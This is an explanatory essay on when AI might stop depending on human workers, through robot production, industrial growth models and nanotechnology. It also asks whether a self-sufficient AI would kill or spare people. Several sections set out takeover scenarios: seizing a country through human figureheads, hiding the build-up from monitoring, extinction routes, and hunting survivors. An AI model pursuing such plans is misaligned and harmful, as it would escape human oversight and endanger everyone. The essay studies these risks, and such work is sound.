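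Some economists object to this way of modelling growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that forecasts of explosive growth assume that doubling capital at least doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually slows. But this could take a long time. If output were proportional to capital to the power of 0.9, the growth rate would fall by only about a fifth while the capital stock grew tenfold, and the stock would have to grow a thousandfold before the rate halved. Diminishing returns of this size would not prevent an industrial explosion, though they would end it sooner.

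### The last few per cent of the work

These estimates assume that machines can do every necessary task. Elsewhere in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sorts the work of his machine economy by what it would take to automate. More than half would be unnecessary without human employees or can be done from a computer. Another 14% consists of operating machines such as cranes, or inspecting and measuring things, where sensors could replace a person's eyes. The remaining third requires movement and manual dexterity.

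Binder guesses that if we had to automate everything today, "a few percent would defeat us". The hardest tasks include routing floppy cables and connecting parts by feel where nobody can see them. Maintenance and repair workers do 18% of the manual work, and he considers their jobs especially hard to automate because breakdowns are rarely routine.

Binder doesn't expect a few tasks that still need people to delay growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and he calculates that production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years, and by then he expects that machines will probably have learned the remaining tasks.

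The same arithmetic can serve as an objection. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, speeding up 95% of a job can make the whole job at most 20 times faster, however large the speedup. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* criticised Davidson and Hadshar for ignoring this law. The 20-fold limit matters only if the economy reaches it before machines learn the last tasks.

Lee's example of the mine in Chile raises a different problem with Binder's calculation, which assumes that freed workers can go wherever the remaining tasks are. If every site needs someone on hand, 1% of the work could require far more than 1% of the workers, and each new mine would increase the number needed.

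But a growing industry can design its new sites to avoid such tasks. Binder suggests building equipment from modules that a robot can pull out and replace, so the repair happens on a bench elsewhere. Cable runs could have enough room for a machine to reach them. Lee's problem is therefore most serious for old equipment built for human hands, and Binder accepts that some work on that equipment may remain manual for a while.

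Binder can treat the last few per cent of the work as a minor problem because people would still be around to do it during the build-out. That is reasonable for an economy under human control, or for an AI that keeps its human workforce. But if an AI had no people and its robots couldn't reconnect a cable inside a transformer, 95% automation would not allow it to grow 20-fold, or even to keep the transformer working.

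### Starting with few robots

A doubling time of one year applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The US economy now makes many consumer goods and relatively few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift from this mix to the right one while keeping people's consumption at its current level. He uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. In the model, at today's working hours, energy output takes about four years to double and two more to double again. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within the first few years.

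Because a self-reproducing industry grows exponentially, starting with a much smaller investment delays it relatively little. Binder considers a robotic sector that receives a fixed share of national output each year and reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13%, the sector doubles the size of the economy in about five years. If the share is 0.1%, or 130 times smaller, doubling the economy takes about twelve years.

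This would help an AI that built its industry inside a working human economy, perhaps through companies it controlled. The twelve-year figure would not apply to an AI that had cut itself off from human suppliers.

### Average and complete supply chains

The tables are also a poor guide to whether a set of machines has reached closure, because they give the dollar value of what each industry buys from the others and don't list every part.

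Even 400 industries only roughly describe an economy that makes millions of products. Binder's equipment figures are rougher still, because the government reports them for only about 70 broad industries. His model therefore uses the same ratio of equipment to output for a chip factory as for the average manufacturer of computers and electronics, even though advanced chip factories are among the most expensive industrial buildings in the world.

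A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip-making might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder replied that chip-making accounts for too little of total capital to be the main obstacle, and that the economy could compensate for long lead times by expanding the sector. But he said that he had not investigated this in detail, and that the problem could be hidden within a larger sector in the data.

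The US economy doesn't contain a complete supply chain either. Thomas estimates that 12.9% of the goods and services that go into US manufactured products come from abroad. Binder's model assumes a closed economy, in effect treating imported goods as things American industry could make by its own average methods. But one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and knowing what an average machine factory buys wouldn't enable anyone to build them.

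Suppose every machine in the two-industry example needs a lens worth a thousandth of its price, and only people can make lenses. If a statistician counts lenses as materials, the table stays the same and the calculated growth rate is still 0.61 a year. But once the lenses run out, the economy can't make more machines, and it shrinks as the old ones wear out.

An AI could try to design machines that needed no lenses, and might have years to do so while people kept supplying lenses. Binder's work is good evidence that a closed machine industry could grow fast, but much weaker evidence of how hard closure is to achieve. A person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented more broadly that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

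### A shortcut through self-replicating machines

Machines might multiply much faster if they were smaller. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* had estimated that a machine shop able to copy itself, with human staff, would double in about a year. The estimate fell to five weeks if the shop ran around the clock, used less durable equipment and had everything built at a fifth of the size. The reduction in size made the largest difference, because most industrial processes run about five times faster at that scale.

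In Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, miniaturisation reaches its limit, and microscopic machines can build a very wide range of structures, including copies of themselves. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, calls the last stage "atomically precise manufacturing". The 2025 note points out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and suggests that such machines could double in days or weeks at the fastest. One reader objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design, so machines might do better.

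An AI that wanted to do without people would have another reason to pursue nanotechnology. If microscopic machines could build what it needed from common materials, it might not need a worldwide supply chain or millions of robots. Alexey Turchin, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, says that Yudkowsky's picture of AI takeover largely depends on nanotechnology because the technology would let an AI prepare in secret, strike everywhere at once, and survive afterwards without human workers. A conventional robotic industry would take longer to build, and people might notice and attack it before it was finished.

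Turchin argues that an AI could replace people with ordinary robots even if nanotechnology doesn't work and superintelligence is impossible. In his scenario, the AI gains control of one country through human figureheads, has robots there build more robots, and attacks the rest of humanity once its industry can run without people. He considers chip factories the main difficulty and suggests that building the robotic industry might take around a year.

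Turchin's one-year timeline looks far too short if Binder's figures are even roughly right, since Binder finds that energy output could not double within the first two years even with full reinvestment. Turchin says the industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, and accepts that hiding it could be difficult. But it might not have to be hidden, because if a government announced a national robotics programme, other countries could see the factories being built without knowing that an AI was behind them. Turchin's scenario is therefore more plausible as a slow, public build-up than as a secret one-year project.

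Cotra regards nanotechnology as a separate route to self-sufficient AI, and finds it hard to be confident that this route is very unlikely. Lee thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something that worked, but might need a new kind of technology that took decades to develop. They disagree mainly about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology, and neither has much direct evidence, because no such AI has existed.

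Scientists have long disagreed about whether general-purpose molecular machines are possible. The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out detailed designs in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat and too sticky to place other atoms precisely. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build complicated structures.

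Molecular machines can replicate themselves, as cells do, but an AI couldn't necessarily make them build whatever it wanted. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in a footnote that fruit flies may not be able to follow arbitrary instructions, since there is no code for programming them as there is for a computer. Binder adds that the fastest-growing microorganisms can't generate electricity or move energy over long distances, so they couldn't power an industrial economy.

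Energy also limits how fast a self-replicating system can grow, because the system has to collect enough to build a copy of itself. Today's solar panels take about a year to produce as much energy as went into making them. Binder estimates that very light panels, designed to last only one year, could allow a solar power system, including the factories that make it, to double in ten days to a month. This would require decades of engineering progress but no nanotechnology. He thinks chips and robots might slow the rest of the economy more, since their supply chains are much longer.

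An AI would still need people's help to take the shortcut. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing humans and robots in the laboratory research that produces the first self-replicating machines. Even then, the AI would be running on ordinary chips. Turchin assumes that it could not transfer its computations to biological material, so it would need the people who work in chip factories at least until biological machines could build or maintain those factories.

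## When might AI stop needing people?

Estimates of how fast a machine industry could grow start from the point when machines can do the work, and forecasters disagree by decades about when that will be. Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that a forecast of powerful AI within a few years can easily become two or three times as long if the definition of "powerful AI" changes. She therefore divides the path to full automation into stages.

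### Removing the humans

Her test is to imagine that nobody could do any work in some sector of the economy, and to ask how far its output would fall. In every major sector so far, the answer has been 100%. Combine harvesters make a farmer far more productive than a medieval peasant, but without farmers they would stand still in the fields and everyone would starve. Cotra marks three thresholds on the way from there to full automation:

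- Adequacy: machines alone can produce something, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the AI systems would cut output more than losing the humans.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the humans left.

Let *Y* be a sector's output when people and AI work together, *Y*ₘ its output without people, and *Y*ₕ its output without AI. Adequacy then means *Y*ₘ > 0, parity means *Y*ₘ > *Y*ₕ, and supremacy means *Y*ₘ > *Y*. With invented numbers, a sector might go through these stages:

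| Stage | People and AI together | Without people | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 2 |

The last two columns need not add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. A sector can reach parity even if neither could produce much alone, for example if its output would fall to 3% without people and 2% without AI. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse unless they agree with its every move.

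The test needs a time limit, which Cotra doesn't give. A wind farm would generate about as much electricity the day after its technicians vanished as the day before, but much less ten years later. The relevant figure for an AI that wants to outlive people is output after the existing machines have worn out.

Adequacy in this long-run sense would also mean that a strike by everyone in the AI production stack would only slow the AI down, though perhaps by a great deal, whereas an earlier strike would eventually have stopped it.

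### Six milestones

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. She expects them in roughly this order:

| Milestone | When Cotra expects it |
|---|---|
| Research adequacy | Within a couple of years, and possibly already |
| Research parity | About two years after that |
| Research supremacy | Within another year |
| Production adequacy, parity and supremacy | Later, once AI is in enough places and has enough actuators |

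She wrote this in 2026, so adding up the intervals puts the research milestones at around 2028, 2030 and 2031.

At the time, she thought that AI agents put in charge of all AI research would get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field a little over several years, and no company would hand over its research to find out.

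Other forecasters give similar dates for software. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, uses a version of parity for programming, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for reaching that point from late 2029 to mid-2028, while his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives just under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. Cotra also made forecasts for software engineering in January 2026 and found within weeks that they looked much too conservative.

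An AI that had reached research supremacy would still run on chips and in buildings made by people. Cotra expects this dependence to end quickly, because systems produced by automated research should learn new skills, including mining and electrical engineering, from far less data than today's AI needs. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she says that AI will probably surpass the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s, and could close the physical loop "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years". She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry for much longer than that, because the industry is lightly regulated, and its companies are keen on new technology and could take over the work of slow suppliers.

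Production adequacy is close to what Cotra means by self-sufficient AI, but an industry that had only just reached it might support very few AI systems. Suppose that without people, the output of chip factories fell by 99%, from 10 million AI chips a year to 100,000. If 30% of working chips fail each year, the rate assumed in the economic model *GATE*, the number in use would settle at 100,000 ÷ 0.3, or about 333,000. The AI population could survive at that size if its machines also maintained the factories and power stations, but it would have to build more factories to grow.

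### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In his discussion with her, Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about how soon AI will be clever enough. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if the necessary mental abilities existed within ten years. Lee doubts that there would be enough suitable bodies for an AI to use. Both acknowledge that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but they disagree about whether the problem is the robots' hands, motors and batteries or the software that controls them. If the problem is software, an update could make every humanoid already built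 more useful, whereas if it is hardware, engineers have to design better robots and factories have to make them.

Cotra and Lee draw different lessons from self-driving cars. Cotra sees them as evidence that minds were the bottleneck, since cars could steer and brake long before software could drive them. Lee notes that ten years ago the software of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already handled 99% of situations correctly. People tried to extrapolate to 99.99%, but it was very hard to predict how long that would take. Lee adds that although the technology now works, Waymo still needs years to build vehicles and get approval before most taxis are driverless.

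Starship's delivery robots, which Lee once expected to see everywhere, are a clearer example of slow expansion because they needed no major hardware breakthrough. But they are weaker evidence about AI production than they seem. A robot that delivers lunch saves someone a few dollars, while a robot that helped build chip factories would relieve a shortage that AI companies are spending enormous sums to escape.

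Lee expects that going from a humanoid prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair will take 10 to 20 years. His median of 50 years therefore leaves roughly 30 to 40 years for developing the prototype and anything else an AI would need. If a good enough robot appeared in 2030, self-sufficient AI would be possible in the 2040s on Lee's timetable. Most of the gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about when such a robot will exist, and a smaller part comes from disagreement about how fast companies could copy it.

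They also have different numbers of robots in mind. Cotra refers to millions of bodies for an AI civilisation of reasonable size, and Lee refers to at least 100 million. If production started at 3 million robots a year, it would have to double five times to get near 100 million a year. That would take five years if production doubled annually, or two and a half if it doubled every six months.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether machines will ever replace the last workers. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the whole system. Output per worker could rise a hundredfold this way, but the industry would still produce nothing without people, so in Cotra's terms it would never reach adequacy. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks too.

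Cotra suspects that disputes like this persist because people look at different periods of history. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she says that those who expect slow change look at the past 150 years, when electricity, television and computers arrived and rich economies kept growing at about 2% a year. Those who expect fast change look at the past 10,000 years, over which growth sped up many times. The first group thinks that enthusiasts always forget the practical obstacles, while the second thinks that sceptics assume an obstacle must exist without checking how large it is. Lee's argument partly fits this pattern, since he says his intuition comes from watching robotics companies take longer than expected. But he also names particular obstacles, including reliability and repair, which people can measure.

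### Robots in late 2026

Factories are making humanoid robots several times faster than a year ago, though nobody knows exactly how many. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025, with production doubling every six months (*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, two research firms counted 19,100 and 22,000 worldwide, while an industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese manufacturers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% on a year earlier (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). The head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000 (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

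The highest count is twice the lowest, and the industry bodies have an incentive to report large numbers. The growth rates are more consistent. The firm that counted 22,000 found an increase of nearly 300% in a year, which means shipments doubled about every six months. IDC's figure implies that they doubled every five months.

Most of these robots aren't doing jobs that people would otherwise do. Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that entertainment, research, education and data collection made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and guiding visitors or shoppers another 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing 5%. Of the 22,000 robots shipped in those six months, then, about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses worldwide, and some of those are on trial. Denain and Rivière consider the current trend unreliable because demand from researchers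 and marketing departments may not indicate how many robots employers would buy.

Prices have fallen enough that cost alone no longer rules humanoids out. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and its smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025. But both are well below adult height, and the basic versions don't have working hands. Shipment figures also don't measure how often the robots break down.

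If robots became able to do most manual work, the supply of parts would at first limit how many could be built. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's current output of precision reducers could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. If humanoid production started at about 50,000 a year and doubled every six months, it would reach that limit in under two years, although suppliers are expanding their output. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China, and two years or more in most Western countries.

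Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand rises sharply at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. This is much faster than Lee's account suggests and somewhat slower than Cotra's one or two years. The estimate assumes that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that build robots, so a superhuman AI might do better. It could also use machines other than humanoids. When Cotra gave a 2.5% chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of 2026, she imagined a sudden leap in AI ability, followed by the AI using about 10,000 existing humanoids or other existing actuators. That leap hasn't happened, but the number of humanoids has grown severalfold.

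The software has improved too. In her discussion with Lee, Cotra points to Google DeepMind videos that show robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. Robots are also working in factories. Yang reports that Agibot's G2 robots are on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and that in March 2026 the Chinese company Galbot announced that its two-armed wheeled robot had passed acceptance on a line at the battery maker CATL.

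Whether such robots are good enough depends on how often they fail and what happens when they do. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a movement succeeds 95% of the time, independently. A robot that drops a part can pick it up again, and two attempts in a row fail only once in 400. But if a job has 20 steps and an error in any of them ruins it, the robot completes only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of jobs. A robot can usually try again when packing but often can't when repairing a chip-making machine, so success on a production line is better evidence about warehouses than about the maintenance jobs Lee has in mind.

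### How much of the production stack runs itself?

Chip factories, power stations and data centres already run from minute to minute with little human involvement. They depend on people mainly to maintain them, handle unusual problems and expand them.

In a modern chip factory, software directs vehicles on overhead rails that carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, still has more than 80,000 employees. Lee questions whether replacing them would be hugely profitable, since the factories might not run much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories. She expects demand for AI chips to outrun TSMC's expansion within a year or two, and Collier, the moderator, adds that the United States lacks enough trained workers for new plants. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable,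 but suspects that the real shortage is of unwritten knowledge held by Taiwanese experts. In that case, general-purpose robots would help only if AI could also acquire that knowledge.

Power stations vary in how many people work on site. Companies run many wind farms, solar farms and hydroelectric plants from distant control rooms and send people only for inspections and repairs. Nuclear plants in the United States must have licensed operators in the control room at all times, so their staffing partly reflects the law, not just what machines can do. Transmission lines need crews everywhere, and a storm can create a lot of unplanned work in places where no robot has worked before.

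Data centres may be the easiest part of an AI's infrastructure to run without people. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with more than 800 servers off Orkney in Scotland and left it on the seabed for two years. The servers failed at about an eighth the rate of a comparable group on land, and nobody replaced the failed ones. An AI could therefore keep a data centre running for years without technicians if it accepted a gradual loss of machines. But the container got its electricity through a cable from the shore, and today's AI servers run hotter and need more elaborate cooling.

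These examples don't add up to a percentage for the whole stack, and a percentage could mislead because a single task that only people can do may be enough to stop everything. A better measure would record how long each stage could run unattended and which tasks would stop it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* begins something similar for software by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A list for AI production would be far longer because it would have to include every supplier.

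### Signs to watch

Cotra and Lee both say their views could change over the next two or three years depending on how many humanoids companies make and what the robots can do. Cotra would also like a graph of how robotic hands improve, and wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If nobody could, hardware would be a more serious obstacle than she thinks. She would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairability.

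Cotra and Lee interpret specialised automation differently. Cotra counts any machine that takes over human tasks in the stack as a sign of progress, whether or not it is humanoid. Lee regards humanoids as the warning sign. If robotics advanced rapidly while few companies bought humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role beside the machines. If humanoids filled a growing share of jobs, he thinks automation could reach 100% after a decade or so.

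Lee also says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments that quadruple in a year look like such a rise, and they should move his forecast somewhat closer to Cotra's, but not all the way. He was imagining robots cheap and reliable enough to do most tasks, and most current ones are performing, teaching or collecting data. Repeat orders from factories would be stronger evidence, as would a fall in the number of technicians needed per hundred robots or a rise in the hours a robot works between repairs.

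The clearest evidence for Cotra would be a factory that kept running without people. A chipmaker could run one plant for a month with nobody inside, leave every breakdown to robots, and publish what went wrong. If the plant still produced good chips, Lee's worry about the night-shift engineer would be much weaker. If it stopped on the third day because of a leaking valve, and similar plants were still stopping for similar reasons in 2032, Cotra's ten-year estimate would look much too short. Neither result would show whether robots could also make the replacement parts.

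## Would machines that no longer needed people let them live?

An AI that depended on human workers would have a strong reason not to kill them all, because doing so would probably destroy it too. That reason would disappear once its machines could run and replace themselves. But people do not usually kill everyone they have no use for, and an AI might not either. Humanity's survival would depend on both the AI's abilities and its goals.

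### Could an AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone or count catastrophes that left survivors.

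Vermeer's team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate overheating of the planet. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, Vermeer expects that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The team found engineered pathogens harder to dismiss, and thought an AI could probably cause a pandemic that killed nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to kill them in some other way. Ordinary climate change would leave habitable places near the poles, but mass-producing much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole planet too hot for people.

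A pandemic could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.1 billion people would leave about 810,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 1,000, the disease would have to kill all but one person in about eight million. The last survivors would also tend to be in places the disease had never reached, such as remote islands, so a deadlier disease would not kill them.

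The team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

The last requirement matters because the AI would still have to deal with survivors after society had collapsed. A self-sufficient AI would already meet it. If the AI had also taken over, it would control factories and weapons and have much less need to hide. This is especially relevant to Vermeer's greenhouse gas scenario, which requires the AI to evade international monitoring. An AI that governed the world could end that monitoring.

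The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, objects more broadly to the study. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory, because they only have to show enough force to make people give up. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. An AI could gain control in a similar way and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

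An AI hunting scattered survivors would benefit greatly from having more time. If 1,000 groups were in hiding and each had a 5% chance of being discovered every year, fewer than one group would remain on average after 135 years. The survivors could last longer by splitting into new groups, but only if they did this about as fast as the AI found the old ones.

The Observatory's reply is convincing as long as the AI keeps control. German rule over the Netherlands lasted five years and ended because other armies were still fighting. But if nobody could challenge the AI's rule, people would survive only if it let them. It would not need a weapon that killed everyone at once, so RAND's doubts about such weapons would be little reassurance.

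### Why an AI might remove people

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even an AI with no feelings about people would kill them. One of his reasons is that people who had built one superintelligence might build another to rival it. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

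Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, answered Soares in a comment. He finds this motive plausible for a weak AI, but thinks a very powerful one could make people harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested that several superintelligent AIs could guard each human, and that this would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

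An AI's fear of people would therefore be strongest soon after it stopped needing them. At that point it might have a few hundred thousand chips and some fragile factories, which eight billion people could attack. It would also have lost its main reason to protect people.

But such an AI might not be sure that it was self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which nobody knows which of the remaining workers are essential. The AI could keep people as insurance. If it saw a 5% chance that people would destroy it and a 10% chance that only they could repair something it couldn't run without, killing them would be the greater risk. It would have less reason to spare people who had no useful skills.

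Soares also points out that living things contain energy. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on the same area. Soares thinks that even a small head start could matter to an AI that wanted to colonise space, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. Christiano considers this gain trivial next to what the AI could save by not keeping the Earth livable.

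An AI's industry could kill people even if the AI had no use for their bodies and no fear of them. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the AI's industry started at today's energy use and doubled it every year, roughly the pace of Binder's model economy, it would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun in under 13 years. The Earth would then warm by about 50 °C, even with no change in greenhouse gases. This assumes that the energy came from nuclear power or from solar collectors in space, since panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. An AI that wanted to avoid this warming could move its industry into space or grow more slowly.

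An AI could kill people this way without wishing to harm anyone. Vermeer says that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable for the three methods his team studied. But his conclusion does not cover an AI that governs the planet and changes the climate for its own purposes, without regard for what lives there.

Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is conflict among AI systems. If they all cooperated, finishing their factories a few days sooner would gain them almost nothing in the long run. But in a war or a race, those few days could decide which of them got most of the resources, and an AI that slowed down to protect people might lose. Soares does not expect long fights of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

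An AI might also have specific preferences about people that would be bad for them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that an AI might develop such preferences because people feature heavily in its training. For example, it might want everyone to approve of it. Greenblatt would count it as death if the AI rewired people's brains without their consent and turned them into extremely different people. He thinks such motives are fairly unlikely because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.

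### What it would cost to spare them

Some people who welcome fast AI progress argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

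The answer follows from the Earth's radius *R*, about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun *d*, about 150 billion metres. By the time sunlight gets here, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², and the Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². The fraction it intercepts is

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that does not mean he will.

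An AI could keep people alive with far less energy than it would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight. As Yudkowsky notes, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Farming would take much more because crops turn only a small percentage of light into food, but an AI with advanced technology might find more efficient ways to make food.

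Christiano and Greenblatt both expect that, for an AI, the main drawback of letting people live would be delay. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that gains nothing by sparing people has no reason to give up even that much. Christiano replies that when the share is so small, a very slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh it. He argues that humanity would willingly spend a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on all sorts of things, including respect for gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist.

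Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one. Likewise, the Sun is so large that an AI would need to care about people only slightly to leave them some sunlight, but we can't infer from the Sun's size whether the AI would care at all.

An AI that cared only slightly about people might also do very little for them. Greenblatt suggests that it could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than either, though he thinks it would probably take less than a billionth of what the AI had.

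### Would an AI care even slightly?

Yudkowsky doubts that a misaligned AI would care even this much. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, he argues that making an AI care slightly is as hard as making it care completely. He compares the problem to building a computer that runs Windows 11 a small fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

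Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust the results. They don't write an AI's values line by line, as the comparison assumes, and a system could pick up a crude concern for people as one habit among many. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, and he knows of no plausible theory of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it won't care about people at all.

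Soares accepts that an AI might care a little about something similar to people. But he points out that people who wanted to preserve nature might still redesign it so that wild animals stopped suffering. An AI that was fond of humanity might likewise replace us with an improved copy, which Soares would count as killing us.

One commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI might learn respect for boundaries instead of fondness for people. Such an AI would not want to create humans, but it would leave existing ones alone. This answers Soares's worry about copies, because replacing someone would violate that person's boundaries. But the AI's respect might give way to its other goals, just as people learn to respect animals and still clear forests when they want the land enough.

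A reader of Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI takeover against the developers' wishes is itself evidence that they failed to give the AI real concern for people, since an AI with that concern probably would not have taken over. The reader puts the chance that such an AI would spare people because of values learned in training at about 1%. That seems too low, because an AI can care about people and still take power from them, as many human rulers have done. But the reader is right that we can't assume an AI that seized power would behave as today's AI systems do on average.

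An AI might also spare people in case somebody was judging it. Christiano gives the example of humans elsewhere who kept control of their own AI. They could run simulations in which other AI systems wrongly believed they had won, then reward those that treated people kindly. An AI that thought it had conquered the Earth couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation.

This reasoning needs only small probabilities. Let *c* be the cost of sparing people as a share of the AI's resources, *t* the probability that it is being tested, and *r* the reward for passing, measured in the same way as the cost. Sparing people is worthwhile if

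*tr* > *c*.

If letting people live takes a billionth of the AI's resources and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the AI is being tested, the reward only has to exceed a thousandth of its resources.

Greenblatt also suggests that the AI might keep humans alive because it could some day meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. It might also spare humans as part of acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate do each other favours because each expects the others to reason in the same way. Soares thinks an AI could plausibly sell scans of human brains to aliens, but he calls one of the main theories of cooperation without communication "mumbojumbo". The reader of Greenblatt's notes objects that the aliens would have to care about the loss of humans in particular. If a trillion happy beings somewhere else would satisfy them just as well, they would have no reason to reward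 the AI for sparing humans.

A more general difficulty is that the AI could also imagine judges who wanted people killed. Greenblatt replies that it is unclear why anyone would care about killing a powerless group of people. If he is right, the possible judges would, on balance, slightly favour mercy, and that could be enough when sparing people would require so little of the AI. But people's survival would then depend on an AI's opinions about beings who may not exist.

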